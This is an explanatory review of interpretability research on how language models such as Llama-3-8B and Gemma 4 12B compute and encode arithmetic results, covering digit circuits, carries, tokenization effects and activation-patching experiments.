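Digit circuits and heuristic neurons may overlap. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the hundreds circuit that responds to results from 900 to 999, and one in the units circuit that responds to even results. The first could equally well be a magnitude feature, because a three-digit number has 9 as its hundreds digit exactly when it is between 900 and 999. The tens digit is better evidence of decimal structure, because the numbers with 5 as their tens digit don't form a single range.

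The circuits probably compute digits more than they convert them into a token. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, addition and subtraction shared only 19% for the units, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds, whereas a step that turns finished digits into a token should work the same way for both operations. Baeumel and colleagues did not study how the model combines the digits into an answer.

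They also examined Gemma 2 9B, which prints one digit at a time. Before the first digit of the answer, the hundreds circuit contained 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer after the operands had arrived, and it lasted until the final layer. The tens circuit was large only in layers 28 to 31, and there was no units circuit. Gemma can compute the later digits in later predictions, apart from a possible carry from the next column. Llama-3-8B has to produce all three digits in one token, which may explain why it has all three circuits at the same time.

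### The result-writing boundary

Both operands must reach the answer position before the model can compute any digit of the sum there. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, pinpointed when this happens in the base Llama-3-8B model. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 347+231 =", with sums from 200 to 999, and the model answered about 99% correctly.

Yan ran the model on two problems and copied hidden states after a given layer from the first run into the second. One version replaced only the state at the answer position, and the other replaced the states at all earlier tokens. A copy succeeded if the model then printed the answer to the first problem. In a separate test, Yan removed the output of every attention layer from a given layer onward.

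| Intervention | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer position | 0–16 | 0% success |
| Copy the answer position | 17–32 | 100% success |
| Copy all earlier tokens | 0–16 | about 99% success |
| Copy all earlier tokens | 17–32 | about 0% success |
| Remove attention | 17–32 | accuracy about 0% |
| Remove attention | 18–32 | accuracy at least 99.9% |

Yan calls the point where control passes to the answer position the result-writing boundary, and places it at layer 16 in some passages and layer 17 in others. Yan also states that the model can do without attention from layer 17 onwards, which contradicts the table. The table's figures are consistent with each other. Attention in layer 17 moves the last necessary information to the answer position, so copying that position works after layer 17, and removing attention is harmless only from layer 18 onwards.

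Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, had found nearly the same boundary by a different method. They replaced the state at each token with its average over many problems that had the same token in the same place. The state at 42, for example, then contained no information about the other numbers in the problem. Doing this in the first 15 layers did little harm to Llama-3-8B's answers. After that, the answer position needed to attend to the earlier tokens in only two layers, 15 and 16. They count layers from zero, so their layer 16 is Yan's layer 17 if Yan counts from one, as the main text of Yan's paper does.

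With all these restrictions, the model still solved 99.5% of the A+B+C problems and 85.4% of the A+B problems that it could normally solve. For A+B+C, about five of the 64 attention heads in the two layers were enough for 95% accuracy. Three of these heads each attend mainly to a different one of the three numbers.

The boundary depends on the task and the model. The restricted model solved at most 2% of word problems and Python programs, probably because understanding them requires combining information from several tokens early on. In GPT-J, the answer position needed access to the other tokens for eight layers, and even then only 64.7% of additions remained correct. A model that prints several tokens also has to use attention again after each one.

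The name "result-writing boundary" is slightly misleading. The boundary shows when the operands have arrived at the answer position, not when the model has computed the sum. Copying the whole state at that position would transfer the answer even if the state contained only the two operands, because later layers could still add them. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 18 does much of the adding.

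Other measurements show how many more layers it takes to reach a token. In the 2025 study, Yan's probes could distinguish neighbouring sums with nearly perfect accuracy from layer 19, but each probe only had to choose among ten sums that differ in their last digit, such as 500 to 509. Probes for single digits across all three-digit sums reached their best accuracy only after layer 28. With the logit lens, the right token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. Mamidanna and colleagues found it among the top three from about layer 24. So after the operands arrive, the model has several layers in which it can compute the sum and convert it to a token, and it needs no further information from other tokens.

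### Changing 423 to 453

Yan used these late layers to edit individual digits of the answer. For a problem whose answer is 423, the edit is meant to change only the tens digit, from 2 to 5, so that the model prints 453.

The edit requires a direction for each tens digit. To find the direction for 5, Yan took the average state at the answer position over sums from 450 to 459 and subtracted the average over the other sums in the 400s. Scaled to length one, this gives û(4, 5), where 4 is the hundreds digit and 5 the tens digit. The edit is

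h' = h − β·û(4, 2) + α·û(4, 5),

where β and α set how strongly to remove the 2 and add the 5. The remaining layers then run normally. An edit counts as successful only if the model prints exactly 453.

Such edits worked well when Yan had learned the directions from sums with the same hundreds digit. They succeeded far less often with directions from another hundreds digit, such as û(7, 2) and û(7, 5). Edits to the units digit also succeeded far less often when Yan used directions learned for a different sum of the tens digits. The failures were worse when the edit changed the digit by more.

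The reason is that the direction for a digit depends on the digits next to it. Yan measured this with the cosine between corresponding directions, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. In this measurement, the directions stand for the sum of the operands' digits in one column, from 0 to 18 for the units, and Yan compared them across different digit sums in the next higher column. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a set of vectors without changing the angles between them, can bring the two sets of directions together:

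| Layer | Units sum, original cosine | Units sum, after rotation | Tens sum, original cosine | Tens sum, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 28 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

To find the rotation, Yan first describes the directions for each context by their coordinates in a small subspace. If the rows of Φ₇ are the coordinates of the tens-digit directions for sums in the 700s, and those of Φ₄ are the same for the 400s, the rotation is the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes

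‖Φ₇R − Φ₄‖.

After this rotation, directions learned from sums in the 700s could edit sums in the 400s almost as well as directions learned from the 400s themselves. Neither a random rotation nor one fitted to the wrong hundreds digit helped.

This repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yan fits R to the same directions it is then used to reproduce, including the one for the new digit. The rotated direction for 5 is therefore nearly a copy of û(4, 5), so its success is unsurprising. An orthogonal matrix can also align any two sets of directions with the same pairwise angles. If the ten digits were equally far apart in each context, a perfect rotation would exist whatever the digits meant. A stronger test would fit the rotation on some digits and use it to edit others.

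### Merging digits into a token

The fall in the original cosine matters more to conversion than the rotation does. At layer 17, the direction for a given units sum is almost the same whatever the tens are, but by layer 28 it depends heavily on them. We would expect this change if the model were merging digits into tokens.

Suppose first that no merging were necessary, because the unembedding row of every number token was a sum of three parts, one for each digit:

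w₄₅₃ = p₄ + q₅ + r₃.

The score of 453 would then be p₄·h + q₅·h + r₃·h, and the unembedding could combine the digits by itself. The same direction would change 423 to 453 and 723 to 753, since w₄₅₃ − w₄₂₃ and w₇₅₃ − w₇₂₃ would both equal q₅ − q₂. Yan's failed transfers suggest that the late layers of Llama-3-8B do not work this way. The MLPs after layer 17 probably replace general directions such as "the tens digit is 5" with directions for particular combinations of digits, and eventually for particular tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for sums ending in 95 would be an intermediate step, since they combine two digits but don't specify the third.

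The timing fits this interpretation, because the cosine falls over the same layers in which the right token rises to the top. But it remains an interpretation, since Yan did not identify the neurons that change the directions. The falling cosine also doesn't prove that the result starts out as digits. A helix would also give a last digit nearly the same direction whatever the tens digit, because its circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit of the sum.

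Evidence from another model with single-token answers suggests that models find an answer's approximate size before its exact value. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied the logit lens to GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers. For larger sums, the top-scoring numbers came close to the right size after the attention step of layer 28, but the exact answer became likely only around layers 35 to 40. This result doesn't rule out separate digits either, because a model that finished each digit separately could show the same pattern if it settled the hundreds digit first.

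The carry swaps are the best evidence that Llama-3-8B treats the columns separately. A more direct test would compare how far the state moves from one sum to the next. On a helix with roughly perpendicular circles, the step from 499 to 500 is about as long as the step from 497 to 498. If the state consists of separate digits, the step from 499 to 500 should be much longer, because all three digits change at once. There are already signs of such jumps in how models represent numbers they read. Cacioli found one between 9 and 10 in Llama 3, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 along the main direction of GPT-J's number representations.

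## What changes when each digit is its own token

Llama-3-8B writes 453 as a single token, so it must determine all three digits at once. Mistral 7B and the Gemma models write each digit as its own token, so they can output the 4 before determining the other two digits, provided they account correctly for any carry into the hundreds place.

Researchers comparing models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens have made two claims. The first is that single-digit tokens make conversion easier to observe, since each prediction has only ten candidates and concerns one decimal place. The second is that single-digit tokens change what a model computes. This second claim needs separate evidence, because the first could be true even if both kinds of model added in the same way.

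### Probing for digits the model has not written yet

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, compared Llama-3-8B with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on prompts such as `147 + 255 =`. At each layer, they trained a separate linear probe for each digit of the sum, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probes on 4,500 problems and tested them on 500, all with sums from 200 to 999.

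In Llama-3-8B, the probes recovered all three digits with high accuracy. In Mistral and Gemma, they were highly accurate only for the hundreds digit, which these models were about to write. They partly recovered the tens digit, and their accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. This matches the digit circuits in Gemma 2 9B, which has no units circuit at this point.

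The three models also differ in their training data and architecture, so the comparison cannot prove that the tokenizer is responsible. A linear probe may miss digits that the model encodes in another form. Baeumel and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' errors were consistent with the probe results.

### One digit of lookahead

They propose that a model with digit tokens looks at the column it is writing and at the next column to the right, but no further. Let t_i be the sum of the operands' digits in column i. The carry into column i depends on t_{i−1} and on c_{i−1}, the carry that the column to the right itself receives. The proposed rule does not know c_{i−1}, so it tries the smallest possible value, 0, and the largest, c_max. This gives two candidates for the carry:

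floor(t_{i−1} / 10) and floor((t_{i−1} + c_max) / 10).

If they agree, the rule uses that carry. If they differ, it picks one at random. With two operands, c_max is 1.

For 147+293, the tens add up to 4 + 9 = 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Either total carries 1 to the hundreds, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is right. For 147+255, the tens add up to 4 + 5 = 9, so they carry 1 to the hundreds only if the units carry, and the answer starts with 4 if they do and 3 if they don't. The units add up to 12, so the sum is 402, but the rule gets the first digit wrong half the time.

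Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 problems for each way carries can affect the hundreds digit. The table gives the share of problems in which the model wrote that digit correctly.

| Situation | Example | Rule's accuracy | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
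| Carry from the tens | 252+163=415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246+155=401 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256+142=398 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Llama-3-8B, which prints these sums as single tokens, scored at least 99% in every row.

The models make errors where the rule predicts them, but fewer than it predicts. A rule that ignores the units must treat the last two situations the same way, so its accuracies on the two would add up to about 100%, however often it added a carry. For example, if it added a carry in 77% of these problems, it would be right 77% of the time when there was a carry and 23% when there wasn't. Mistral's two accuracies add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so both models must have some information about the units.

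The overall scores lead to the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of first digits right, close to Gemma's 97.1% and somewhat above Mistral's 94.6%. But they treat all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Two random digits sum to 9 in 10% of cases, so the rule would get only about 95% right. Even the best strategy that ignores the units, which is to always assume no carry when the sum is 9, would get only about 95.5%. In the published version of the paper, which replaces Gemma-7B with two Gemma 2 models, the larger one reached 98.8%.

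This is consistent with the weak probes for the units digit. To find the carry, a model needs to know only whether the units digits add up to 10 or more. A rough estimate of the whole sum would often be enough, even if it gave little information about the last digit. A noisy carry, like the one in Qwen3-4B, would also cause most of its errors where the tens digits add up to 9.

The published version reports another sign that these models use the size of the whole sum. After wrongly starting 246+155 with a 3, a model tends to continue to 391, and after wrongly starting 256+142 with a 4, it writes 400. In both cases, the later digits bring the number closer to the correct answer, whereas adding each column separately would have given 301 and 498. Baeumel and colleagues also found a circuit that passes on carries from the next column, and confirmed its role by intervening on it. One-digit lookahead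 is therefore probably part of the computation, but not all of it.

Longer sums give some evidence that models estimate carries one at a time. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined additions with exactly 15 error-prone carries, which it calls close carries. Some models got about as many of these right before their first mistake as would be expected if each carry succeeded or failed independently.

### Adding more than two numbers

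Adding more operands allows larger carries. With four, the largest possible carry, c_max, is 3, so the carry is uncertain whenever the next column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. In 186+261+198+256, the tens add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3, depending on the ones. Baeumel and colleagues used this reasoning to predict how often a model should get the first digit right. They compared the predictions with results on 5,000 three-digit addition problems for each number of operands, with no solved example in the prompt.

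| Operands | Predicted | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 94.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 79.2% | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 72.3% | 80.4% | 82.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 43.6% | 15.8% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 16.1% | 10.5% | 58.6% |

Mistral and Gemma follow the downward trend for up to about six operands, then fall far below the prediction. With one solved example in the prompt, they come closer to the prediction. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that models rarely see sums this long in training.

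The agreement is weaker evidence for limited lookahead than it seems, because much of the predicted decline comes from assuming the model chooses between the two possible carries at random. With four random operands, a rule that used only one column but always chose the more likely carry would get the carry into the hundreds right about 95% of the time. The published version calls the prediction an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that guesses at random.

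Llama-3-8B's decline suggests another possible cause, that models are bad at adding long columns whatever their tokenizer. Its first token contains up to three digits, so the model already has to compute the columns next to the first digit. Its accuracy on the first digit still falls to 66% with eight operands.

To test lookahead in Llama-3-8B, Baeumel and colleagues had it add pairs of six-digit numbers, so that it had to print each sum as two tokens. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, the hundreds add up to 9, and a carry from the tens passes through them into the first token. The model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such problems, but not when the carry came directly from the hundreds. Three-digit tokens therefore move the lookahead problem to the boundary between tokens rather than removing it. The test had no problems in which the hundreds add up to 9 without a carry from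 the tens, so it does not show whether the model guesses when the hundreds add up to 9 or always leaves the carry out.

### Changing only the output tokens

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training small four-layer transformers from scratch on three-digit addition. They independently varied whether the operands and the answer appeared as digits or as whole-number tokens. All digit sequences started with the units, so a model writing digits never needed a carry from a column it had not reached.

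They then trained linear probes at the = sign, before the model had written anything:

| Operands | Answer | Sums correct | Digits of the sum that probes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units only |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three, by the last layer |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, by the last layer |

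When the model wrote digits, the probes for the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer, no matter how the operands appeared. This is the strongest evidence that tokenization changes what a model computes, because the models were otherwise the same.

Baeumel and colleagues attribute the result to training, which rewards a model at each position only for predicting the next token. A model that writes the units digit first therefore gains nothing at that position from also working out the tens. When a three-digit number is a single token, the model has to get all three digits right at once, and the training signal doesn't identify which digit of a wrong answer was incorrect.

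They also conclude that the form of the input has little effect on performance. The shape of the training curves supports this, but the accuracies do not fully support it. Among models that print whole numbers, those that read digits got 98.9% right and those that read whole numbers got 85.3%, based on the five best training checkpoints of each kind.

Ordinary text puts the leading digit first, so a model needs information about later columns before training rewards it for predicting them. Baeumel and colleagues report that models work out some of this information at that point, which is consistent with the tens digit being partly recoverable in Mistral and Gemma. Gemma 4 12B keeps the whole sum while it writes the digits, so a model can hold more of the answer than its next token requires.

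### When addition alone produces usable remainders

The tokenizer can also affect whether a model develops usable periodic features. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition, using a tokenizer that splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits. In one task, operands had up to nine digits and often took several tokens. In the other, all operands and sums were below 1,000, so each was a single token.

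With the longer numbers, a linear classifier could recover n mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the number embeddings. This was true of models trained with either Muon or AdamW, with two random initializations for each optimizer. With the shorter numbers, the classifier stayed near chance. These models were also less reliable. With AdamW, only one of two runs eventually learned to solve sums outside its training data.

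Fu and colleagues test for remainders directly because, as their LSTM showed, a periodic peak does not guarantee that a classifier can recover them. They prove the point with an artificial embedding that places every number from 0 to 999 on a line at

e(n) = A·(n mod 10) + B·floor(n/10).

If A = 5 and B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18, and those ending in 4 start at 20, so a linear classifier can easily separate the last digits. If A = 5 and B = 50, then 3 is at 15, 4 is at 20 and 13 is at 65, so the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier can cut the line into at most ten pieces, so it gets no more than 10.9% right. The peak at period 10 is equally high in both cases because it measures how far apart the average positions of the ten last-digit groups are, which depends only on A. To separate the groups, a linear classifier also needs the numbers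 within each group to lie close together.

Why would longer numbers lead to usable remainders? If a_i and b_i are now three-digit chunks, and γ_i is the carry from the chunk to the right, the answer's chunk is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000.

The model must learn sums that wrap around at 1,000, unless every sum is below 1,000. A number's remainder modulo 1,000 determines its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. These models use the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so training for the right output also shapes the embeddings.

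The long and short tasks also differ in how many distinct problems they contain, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenizers on the same six-digit additions. The model learned usable remainders with the tokenizer that splits numbers into three-digit chunks, but not with the one that gives most numbers a single token. This supports the claim that tokenization changes what a model learns, although the second tokenizer needs many more number tokens, so the model sees each one less often.

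An experiment with other number bases suggests that wrapping around is not enough for models to learn remainders. In base 15, the models learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, but in base 16 they learned none. If wrapping around were enough, the base-16 models should at least have learned to tell odd numbers from even ones. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so a model can split the problem into two smaller ones, whereas 16 is a power of 2.

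These results come from models that split numbers into chunks rather than single digits and were never trained on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues could recover n mod 10 almost perfectly from the embeddings of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, which both write small sums as single tokens. A model can evidently learn remainders from general text, whether or not its answers span several tokens.

### Spaces that make room for a carry

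Even when each digit is its own token, the layout of the answer can affect accuracy. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. With a space token between digits, three runs reached 89%, 80% and 78% accuracy. Without spaces, a single run reached 1%.

Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1, and here they go up to 30. For column c, counted from the units at zero, the digit and the next carry are

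d_c = (S_c + γ_c) mod 10 and γ_{c+1} = floor((S_c + γ_c) / 10),

where S_c is the sum of all digit products that belong in the column. In 123 × 456 = 56,088, the thousands column has S₃ = 2·4 + 1·5 = 13 and receives a carry of 3. The total is 16, so the column's digit is 6 and it passes on a carry of 1.

In the spaced format, the model predicts each digit at the space before it. Satariyan and colleagues found that the hidden states at the space before the thousands digit form a ring. In the fourth of the six layers, the position on the ring corresponds to the carry. After the last layer, the states are no longer ordered by carry but grouped by output digit. Researchers can therefore observe the model turning a carry into a digit at a single position.

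To check that the model uses these states, Satariyan and colleagues copied them between problems with the same column sum but different carries. In the example, replacing the carry of 3 with 5 should change the thousands digit from 6 to 8. When they replaced a carry of 10 with 5, the digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. But the copied state might contain the column's total instead of the carry, which would lead to the same digit because the column sums match.

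The carry into the next column, the ten-thousands, takes a different route. In the third and fourth layers, copying the state at that column's own space had no effect, but copying the state at the space before the hundred-thousands digit worked in 36% to 39% of cases. The model writes the hundred-thousands digit first, and that digit already depends on the carry, so the model seems to compute the carry there and then pass it to the next space. Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the attention heads that would do this.

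This experiment mainly supports the claim about observation, because the carry is easier to find at a position that has no digit of its own. It also shows that layout can affect what a model learns, but both formats used the same digit tokens. The spaces may help because, without them, each position has to represent one digit while predicting the next. They also give the model more positions at which to compute, which may help too. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet tested these explanations against each other.

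### The same count in four formats

Researchers can also ask a trained model to write the same quantity in different formats, without changing the model. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, showed models a list of identical items, such as a, a, a, and asked how many there were. They asked for the answer as an integer, in English words, as four spaced digits (0 1 4 2 for 142) or as the last digit alone. For each format, they estimated the list length up to which the model usually gave the exact answer. A dash means the model did not follow the format.

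| Model | Integer | Words | Spaced digits | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with reasoning | 367 | 295 | 297 | at least 479 |
| GPT-5.4 | 212 | 193 | 212 | 203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 75 | 75 | 50 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | 32 | – | 33 |

No format was consistently better. Across the seven models that followed the instructions, the limit for words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times the limit for integers, with a median of 1.00. The limit on counting therefore seems to arise mostly before the model writes its answer. Changing a trained model's output tokens differs from changing them during training, as Baeumel and colleagues did. Asking for a new format in the prompt requires a different conversion, but the model can still use the count it already learned to compute.

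The errors of Gemini 3.7 Flash support the same conclusion. Beyond its limit, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors with integers, 31 of 62 with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model got it right in 233 of 240 tests, with lists of up to 479 items. So the model loses the hundred before it writes the final answer but keeps the last digit.

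However, Gemini 3.7 Flash generates a median of about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it could have written the wrong number there and then copied it into each format. Gemma 4 26B answers immediately, so it can't have done this, and its most common error also appears in both formats. Its answer was exactly 10 too low in 11 of 49 errors with integers and 14 of 42 with words. Dai and Fan found no model that answers immediately and counts far enough to test the missing hundred in the same way.

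## Gemma 4 12B: a number held in reserve while its digits are written

Gemma 4 12B writes 52 one digit at a time. When it is about to write the 5, it could already hold the 2 in a form that doesn't affect the 5, or it could work out the 2 at the next step. Juan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by changing the number inside the model just before it wrote the first digit. They found a part of the internal state that has little effect on the first digit but largely determines the second. The model turns this part into a digit one step later, within its last few layers. No other study has observed the conversion of a number into a digit token so directly.

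### Four ways to reach 52

The model had to add or subtract whole numbers from 0 to 99, with results in the same range. Each problem appeared either as text or as a picture of the same characters in black on a white square. The only text given with the picture was "Output ONLY a number", so the model could get the operands only from the image.

Gemma 4 12B suits this comparison because it has no separate network for vision. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the model cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and uses little more than a single matrix to turn each patch into a vector like a token embedding. Text and images then pass through the same layers and share one residual stream.

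Juan and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning mode, so it had to answer at once, and used only problems that it solved in both formats. For each of the four combinations of format and operation, they trained a causal subspace on the state after layer 43 of 48, at the last position of the prompt. Linear probes read the result much better from about layer 35 onwards, but the result's representation is most stable in layers 42 to 44. They chose 22 dimensions, the smallest size they tried that kept at least 90% of the accuracy of a 32-dimensional subspace in all four cases. After a swap, the model wrote the donor's complete number in 83% of text additions, 86% of text subtractions, 75% of image additions and 69% of image subtractions.

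The subspaces for text and images do not point in the same directions. When Juan and colleagues used a subspace trained on text to swap numbers in images, or the reverse, they recovered on average only 53.2% of the effect of the subspace trained for that format. They then fitted the formula

Δz_image ≈ α·Q·Δz_text,

where Δz is the change in the 22 coordinates from one number to another, Q is an orthogonal matrix and α is a single scale factor. With Q alone, recovery rose to 71.8%, and with both it rose to 91.4%. An unrestricted linear map reached 96.3%, so one rotation and one scale factor account for nearly all of the correspondence. This is stronger evidence than the rotation of digit directions in Llama-3-8B, because Juan and colleagues tested theirs on problems that they had left out of the fit.

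The changes are also smaller for images than for text, by a factor of about 0.7. Mapping text to images gives a ratio of about 0.65, and mapping images to text gives 1/1.28, or 0.78. The estimates differ because a least-squares fit shrinks α whenever the match is imperfect, so the actual ratio lies between them.

### Directions that the digit scores cannot see

Text and images might share this arrangement only because the model is about to write the same digit in both. To test this, Juan and colleagues separated the directions that affect the digit scores from the rest of the subspace. If the columns of R are the 22 directions of the subspace, the procedure is:

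1. Take the digit span, the nine dimensions that remain of the ten digit rows of the unembedding once their average is subtracted. Let U be a matrix whose nine columns are perpendicular directions of length one that span it.
2. Compute UᵀR, a table of 9 rows and 22 columns that gives the overlap between every digit direction and every direction of the subspace.
3. Rotate the 22 directions among themselves until the first nine contain all of this overlap. These nine are the readout directions D. The other thirteen are the hidden directions L, for which UᵀL = 0.

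This rotation leaves the swap itself unchanged. Suppose an edit adds the vector Lx to the state. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the difference between the scores of digits i and j then changes by

(w_i − w_j) · Lx = 0.

The edit can favour one digit over another only if a later layer first translates it into other directions.

The finding concerns what the thirteen hidden directions contain. Their existence follows from algebra, because nine conditions can exclude at most nine of 22 dimensions. Any subspace of this size therefore has at least thirteen directions that do not affect the digit scores.

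The readout directions are less closely tied to the digit scores than their name suggests. Only about 10% of the subspace's squared length (2.2 of 22) lies in the digit span. Divided among the nine readout directions, that is an average squared cosine of about 0.25, or a typical angle of 60° between a readout direction and the digit span. Much of D therefore does not show up in the digit scores either.

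The overlap is small, but swaps don't succeed without it. The table shows how often the model wrote the donor's complete number after a swap, on a separate set of test pairs.

| Problems | Full swap | Digit span removed | Nine random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text addition | 82.6% | 0.8% | 63.4% |
| Text subtraction | 86.5% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| Image addition | 74.7% | 0.5% | 33.9% |
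| Image subtraction | 69.5% | 0.3% | 56.0% |

Juan and colleagues left the digit span out of the swap, so the model kept the original problem's digit information. It therefore usually wrote the original first digit, and after that it could not complete the donor's number. The near-zero scores do not show whether the hidden directions contain the number.

To find out, Juan and colleagues averaged the hidden coordinates over all problems with the same result, which gave one point per number for each combination of format and operation. They used 80 of the 100 numbers to fit a scaled rotation from one combination to another. Then they applied it to the points for the remaining 20 numbers and checked which of the other combination's 20 points was nearest to each. The nearest point was the correct one in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5% by chance, and the correct point was among the nearest five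 in 98.8%.

These 20 numbers were held out when fitting the rotation, but not when training the causal subspaces. Thirteen random dimensions outside the digit span also did much better than chance, at 38.3%. Information about the number is evidently spread over much of the residual stream, and the hidden directions contain an unusually large share of it.

### Combining 52 with 57

The hidden directions identify the number, but copying them alone made the model write the donor's number in only 3.2% to 6.4% of cases. Juan and colleagues suspected that these directions matter for a later digit, and tested this by taking the two parts of the subspace from different donors.

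For example, the original problem might be 17+14=, with the answer 31. The readout directions come from a problem whose answer is 52 and the hidden directions from one whose answer is 57:

h_mixed = h₃₁ + DDᵀ(h₅₂ − h₃₁) + LLᵀ(h₅₇ − h₃₁).

Both donors lead to a 5 as the first digit, so the model should write 5 first whichever part of the state it uses. The second digit then shows which part it uses.

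Across 1,009 such combinations, the model wrote the number from the hidden directions (57 in the example) in 69.2% of cases and the number from the readout directions (52) in 3.7%. When both parts came from the same donor, it wrote that donor's number in 79.9% of cases, which is the most one can expect from an edit of this size. The probability of the shared first digit was nearly the same with mixed donors (0.965) as with a single donor (0.963).

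In a further 1,536 combinations, Juan and colleagues supplied the first digit themselves and measured the probabilities for the second. In terms of the example, they were:

| Readout directions | Hidden directions | Probability of 2 | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 52 | from 52 | 0.824 | 0.010 |
| from 52 | from 57 | 0.040 | 0.737 |
| from 52 | unchanged, from 31 | 0.132 | 0.087 |

With mixed donors, 7 was the most probable second digit in 77.6% of cases. An unrelated donor that shared the first digit raised the probability of 7 to only 0.020, so the effect depends on which number the hidden directions hold. In the last row, the hidden directions still belong to 31, so one would expect the model to favour 1 and write 51. The remaining probability is 0.78, so 1 could be the most probable digit.

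The first digit depends mostly on the readout directions. When a donor called for a different first digit, copying its readout directions alone gave that digit a probability of 94.7%, and copying its hidden directions alone gave it 14.0%.

Juan and colleagues also combined donors that differ in both digits, such as 52 in the readout directions and 67 in the hidden ones. The model should then write 57, with the 5 from 52 and the 7 from 67. It wrote such a hybrid in 51.6% of cases, although the hybrid was neither donor's answer nor the original one. It wrote the readout donor's full answer, 52 in this example, in only 4.7%. With an unrelated number in the hidden directions, it wrote a hybrid ending in that number's last digit in 49.1% of cases.

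The experiment gave the same pattern in Mistral AI's Ministral-3-14B, which also writes one digit per token. Its 32-dimensional causal subspace had nine readout directions and 23 hidden ones. Replacing the number in the hidden directions lowered the probability of the shared first digit only from 0.979 to 0.971. For the second digit, the probability of the readout donor's digit fell from 0.332 to 0.059, while that of the hidden donor's digit rose from 0.058 to 0.323.

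Control over the complete answer was much weaker in this model than in Gemma. Ordinary swaps succeeded in only 30% to 40% of cases, so the 32 dimensions probably miss much of what determines the answer. Random hidden dimensions identified numbers in 72.3% of cases, compared with 93.4% for the trained ones. The number is spread even more widely outside the digit span.

### Through the attention cache to the second digit

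After writing the 5, the model starts a new computation at the next position. The residual stream there begins with the embedding of the token 5, which the edit did not change. Attention is the only link to the earlier position. At every position, each layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream and caches them. At later positions, the layer compares a new query with the cached keys to determine how much weight to give each earlier position, and it retrieves information from the values according to those weights.

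Juan and colleagues edited the state after layer 43, so only the cache entries of later layers can reflect the edit. They made no further change at the second step. To see when the hidden number affects the digit scores, they compared two changes in the nine digit coordinates after layer ℓ of the second step:

r_swap = Uᵀ(h_mixed − h_matched) and r_natural = Uᵀ(h₅₇ − h₅₂).

The first is the effect of replacing 52 with 57 in the hidden directions one step earlier. The second is the difference between ordinary runs on problems with the answers 57 and 52. A cosine of 1 between them means that the earlier edit shifts the digit scores in the same direction as a real change of answer, while a cosine of 0 means that the shift has no component in that direction.

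The cosine was 0.11 after layer 44 and 0.72 after layer 45, and its median was 0.85 after the last layer. So most of the conversion happens within about one layer, right after the edited information becomes available.

Juan and colleagues attribute the jump at layer 45 to attention reading the edited cache. But layer 44 computes its keys and values from the state after layer 43, so it should already be able to read the edit. Either attention in layer 44 retrieves little of the number, or it retrieves the number in a form that cannot yet affect the digit scores and layer 45 converts it into one that can. The cosine alone cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measures only the nine digit coordinates.

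The experiment also covers only the second digit. The first digit is already in the readout directions at layer 43, so the model must have converted it earlier.

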